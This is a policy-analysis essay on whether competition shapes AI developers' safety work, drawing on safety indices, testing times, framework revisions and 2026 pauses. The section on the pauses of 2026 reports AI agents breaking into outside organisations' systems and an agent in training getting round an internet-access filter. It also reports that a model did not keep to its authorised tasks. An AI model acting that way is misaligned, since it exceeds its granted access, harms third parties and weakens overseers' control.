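AI developers publish nothing like the quality scores that Hill and Stein used to judge how carefully biologists worked. The broadest attempt to compare developers' safety work is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies. The institute, a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from new technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded the companies.

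### Money and compute

None of the 37 indicators measures a company's total safety spending or the share of its compute that goes to safety work. The institute chose indicators it could find evidence for, and it notes that companies rarely disclose even what they invest in protecting their models from theft. The 5 percent of compute that goes to safety research in Gan's model therefore remains an assumption.

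Companies say more about the money they give to outside researchers. In February 2026, OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. That equals about 80 minutes of OpenAI's planned spending on compute for 2026. The index also lists a Google DeepMind fund giving $5–15 million a year, though this figure comes from a third-party directory of grants. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has promised $25 billion in total, including at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. But the promise covers medical research as well as "AI resilience", so the total does not show how much will go to safety.

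Grants are a poor guide to what a company spends on its own safety work, and even in a full budget, the amount for safety would depend on what counts as safety. Suppose a company with $2 billion of compute uses $40 million of it for safety research and $100 million to train a model to follow instructions, which makes the model both more useful and less likely to do harm. The company could truthfully report that safety receives 2 percent of its compute, or 7 percent if it includes the instruction training.

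### Staff and publications

The institute's survey asked how many full-time researchers and engineers worked in each company's technical safety teams. Only the Chinese developer Z.ai gave a number, "10+", for a team that works on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named their teams but did not give their sizes. These three companies probably employ many more safety researchers than Z.ai, but outsiders cannot tell whether their safety teams have grown as fast as the rest of each company.

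A headcount would also not show how much authority safety staff have. At OpenAI, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leaders may reject its advice, although a board committee oversees their decisions. A small team that can block a release might delay more dangerous releases than a much larger team that can only give advice.

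The Future of Life Institute counted papers published by nine AI companies since 2023 that could help prevent large-scale harm, excluding work on making models more capable. It found 127, of which 114 came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The nine companies published 40 such papers in 2024 and 41 in 2025, while OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold over those two years.

The count of papers is not enough to conclude that safety research stood still. Google DeepMind has delayed some papers for commercial reasons, which may also lead companies to keep their best safety methods secret. The count gives a short paper the same weight as the result of two years' work. In mid-2025, the institute took over compiling the collection from Zach Stein-Perlman, the researcher who had built most of it. DeepSeek has no papers in the count, but it publishes its models and some intermediate versions from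 training, which outside safety researchers can study.

### Testing time

The survey also asked for the longest period for which an outside tester had continuous access to a model before its release. Two companies chose "more than two weeks", although "more than three" was also an option. These are maximums, so most testers may have had less time.

Testing may also start late. OpenAI said that outside testers finished their work only after its own staff had begun using the model widely. OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of them, and OpenAI has to approve what they publish about the period before release. These testers have some of the same reasons to be lenient as the garages in New York.

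In April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), says the company now releases models more often and wants automated tests that can keep up, with deeper checks from time to time. This may explain the shorter reviews.

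A shorter test may be just as good if it is automated. A team that once spent four weeks putting 1,000 dangerous questions to a model by hand might now get the answers in an hour. But uplift trials still need human volunteers, because they compare a group that attempts a risky task with a model's help to a group that attempts it without. According to the index, none of the nine companies had run such a trial on the flagship models it assessed. A fall in testing time would therefore be more worrying if it came from dropping tests that need people than if it came from automating the others.

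### Independent ratings

The table combines the index's scores and paper counts with Epoch AI's estimates of how far each company's model trailed the frontier in 2026. An A is worth 4 points, a C is worth 2 and an F is worth 0.

| Company | Safety score | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 | Position in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 46 | Has led |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 28 | Has led |
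| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 40 | Has led |
| Meta | 1.32 | 9 | 6 months behind |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0 | 7 months behind |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | 4 | 5 months behind |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0 | 6 months behind |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0 | 6 months behind |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0 | 16 months behind |

Small differences in score mean little because the reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators and not every reviewer graded every subject. The institute also gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The gap between the top three and bottom three companies is too wide to be explained by weighting, but it could partly reflect differences in openness. The institute admits that it often cannot tell whether a company does little on safety or just discloses little, and that it cannot check most of what companies claim.

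The five companies that answered the survey also have the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also helps a company's grade, because it supplies evidence and is itself an indicator. xAI did not answer in 2026, for the first time, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Another indicator gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, though a company could reject that call and still test its models thoroughly.

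The Future of Life Institute hopes that publishing safety grades for AI companies will put their reputations at stake and so offset the commercial pressure to neglect safety. If this works, companies with more to lose from a bad reputation should improve faster. They might also improve the documents that reviewers read without changing much else.

### Established firms and later entrants

xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all date from 2023, and their average score is 0.48. The three companies that have led Epoch AI's capability index average 2.32. This looks like evidence that new entrants take less care, but Anthropic was itself an entrant in 2021 and has the highest score of all. Meta and Alibaba are much older and richer than Anthropic, yet they score half as much or less.

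The founders' aims could explain Anthropic's result. The company is unusual in that a trust whose members own no shares will eventually choose most of its board. Size also matters, because a large company can more easily spare people to write policies and answer surveys. Chinese developers work under binding national rules and publish fewer policies of their own, so the institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. Regulation does not guarantee a good score, since Mistral is based in the European Union and came last.

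A company's position in the race may affect its score for a reason unrelated to competitive pressure. The first developer to build a model that can find unknown software flaws has to work out how dangerous the model is. A developer that reaches the same capability eight months later can point out that criminals already have access to something similar, and might reasonably run fewer tests. Leaders would then score higher than followers even if competition had no effect on how careful any company was.

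The scores are also consistent with the idea that competitors who fall behind take more risks, though the laboratory evidence for it is weak. Causation could also run the other way, if a good safety record helps a company recruit researchers and so take the lead. With only nine companies, the index cannot show which of at least five possible explanations is correct.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

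The companies' policies give more direct evidence, because some state what the company will do if a rival takes less care. OpenAI's framework sets two danger levels for capabilities such as helping to make biological weapons. A model that reaches the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has decided what those safeguards should be.

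*Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the new version, says the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed and publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "more protective", presumably than its rival's.

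The reasoning is that safeguards on one model prevent less harm when criminals can use another. Suppose the annual chance of a severe attack is 1 percent while every developer protects its models. One unprotected model raises it to 5 percent, and a second raises it to 5.5 percent. The second developer can say that dropping its safeguards adds just half a percentage point. But if the first developer later restores its safeguards, the risk stays near 5 percent, because attackers can switch to the second model. Adjustments that each looked harmless could therefore be hard to undo. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival limits the damage but may not prevent it.

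Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew immediate criticism. The same update no longer required tests of whether a model could spread disinformation, making them voluntary.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. That month, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this commitment with two lists. One contains what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do, and the other what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the second list unilaterally, but it has made separate commitments for cases in which it is confident that other relevant developers are following that list too.

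The difference matters most for the most capable systems. Under the second list, developers of AI that could do the work of large research teams should argue convincingly that even attackers backed by a powerful state could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises ambitious security projects, detailed logs of its AI development and outside review of its risk reports, but it does not guarantee that these will be enough.

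Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a company executive as saying that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

According to The Edge Singapore, Anthropic said it would no longer delay potentially dangerous development if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The median lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks, so a company might seldom have a significant lead. Anthropic's condition supports the hypothesis that a more secure leader would take more care. But it is only a statement of intent, and a company that wanted to drop an expensive promise for profit would also have good reason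 to blame its rivals.

Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their commitments to pause, according to the index. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to weaken before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

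None of this proves that the companies now spend less on safety. Anthropic's new policy requires it to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, which the old policy did not. This combination of a weaker promise to stop and fuller disclosure resembles the effect of competition on American banks. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026 and kept the appendix on competitors.

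### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, both companies stopped valuable work without any agreement binding their rivals. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. It paused more of its work in September, after an agent in training got round a filter on its internet access. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

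In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. For several weeks it paused its higher-risk training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error, and it reassigned engineers.

The incidents explain the timing better than competition does. The same few companies were competing in February, when Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, and in August, when it paused. By August, however, both developers had seen their own systems attack outsiders. A single visible failure may have done more for safety than any change in the number of rivals, although this does not show that the companies would have done the same with a hundred rivals.

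Regulation may have contributed. In June, the US Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release, citing national security. A company that feared another such order might prefer to stop before receiving one. OpenAI's framework also required it to halt development in some circumstances, so it may have held back partly to follow its own existing rule.

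Concern for reputation is harder to separate from concern for the public. Business customers do not want an AI agent that attacks other companies, and investors do not want to pay for the lawsuits. If OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra mainly because customers would have noticed the fault, the decision shows that the market can punish visible failures. It is weak evidence of how OpenAI would treat a danger its customers could not see.

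A secure lead could explain OpenAI's first pause, because OpenAI had set most of the records on Epoch AI's index and the two-week pause was less than a third as long as the median lead. The pause would have wasted about $1.9 billion of compute if every chip had stood idle, but the real cost was certainly lower because OpenAI paused only some of its training and could use chips for other work. Giving up a release probably cost more, but OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

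A lead explains Anthropic's behaviour less well. It had said it would not delay without a significant lead, yet it paused some training in August and later postponed its next training run by at least six weeks. It may have believed its lead was large enough, or the danger may have become too plain for that condition to matter. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, fearing domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It more likely refused because of the founders' aims, or to keep employees who share them, than because of its market position. The index's reviewers still criticised other military work that Anthropic had accepted.

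### What experts and employees say

Experts can judge pressures that do not appear in published figures. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or social damage on a similar scale.

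One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race for advantage and release unsafe systems. Another was the concentration of power and wealth among those who control powerful AI. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophe within five years.

| Risk | Present practices continue | Practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |
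| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |

The experts were about equally worried about racing and concentrated power, since the difference in the first column is much smaller than the margin of error. They expected practical safeguards to reduce the danger from racing more than the danger from concentrated power, which may mean they thought racing was easier to fix. On these figures, a government that tried to stop the race by leaving AI to one company would replace one danger with another that is harder to reduce.

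The percentages are opinions, and Saeri and colleagues warn against reading them as calibrated forecasts. Some participants volunteered for the survey, and they may worry about AI risk more than their colleagues do. Each participant also rated only the risks they knew well, which could raise the estimates further. Nobody asked participants how the danger would change with two developers instead of five, and the question about racing covered governments as well as companies.

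Employees know more about particular decisions. Many of the senior lab staff who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter about competitive pressure, presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Their admission that the pressure exists is therefore somewhat credible. It also came before Amodei's pacing proposal, so it was not just support for a chief executive's plan.

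But the signatories chose to sign, and colleagues who felt no such pressure had no reason to sign. A general statement also does not show which test a company shortened, which rival it was worried about, or what it would have done without that rival. An engineer who could show that managers cut a four-week test to one week on the day a competitor announced its model would provide much stronger evidence.

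### What disclosure could reveal

At any one time, all these companies face much the same rivals. Comparing them can therefore show how a company's position or aims affect its safety work, but not how that work would change if the industry had fewer firms. Comparing different years does not isolate the effect of competition either, because capabilities, laws, revenue and public concern have changed along with the number of competitors.

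Better records would at least allow a test of competitive pressure. For each major release, a developer could report:

- the staff time and compute it used for safety tests, under a definition common to all developers
- how long its own staff and outsiders tested the model, and what kinds of test they ran
- the date on which it planned to finish testing, recorded before testing began
- any later change to the plan, with the reason
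- the serious faults that testers found, and whether the developer repaired them before release

The planned date is the most useful item. With it, researchers could compare planned and actual testing time when a rival unexpectedly launched a strong model halfway through the tests, and when no rival did. A company's aims, size and country would matter less, because researchers would be comparing each company's testing with its own plan.

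Within a few years, the industry might produce enough data to detect whether interruptions by rivals affect testing time. Suppose five developers each release six models a year, rivals interrupt half of the tests, and the gap between planned and actual testing time has a standard deviation of 10 days. Researchers would then have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-day effect with one year of records, and the same chance of detecting an effect of about six days with three years of records.

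These records would measure the effect of a close rival, which differs somewhat from the effect of having more firms. To measure the latter, researchers would need to see what other developers did after one merged, failed or reached the frontier for the first time. Such events are rare, so the records would have to exist before the next one.

Developers would object to showing rivals their release plans. They could instead file the plans with outside evaluators or a public body, which would publish the results after each release. The evaluators would also have to look at what happened during the tests, because a company could earn a good record by planning a short test and finishing it on time.
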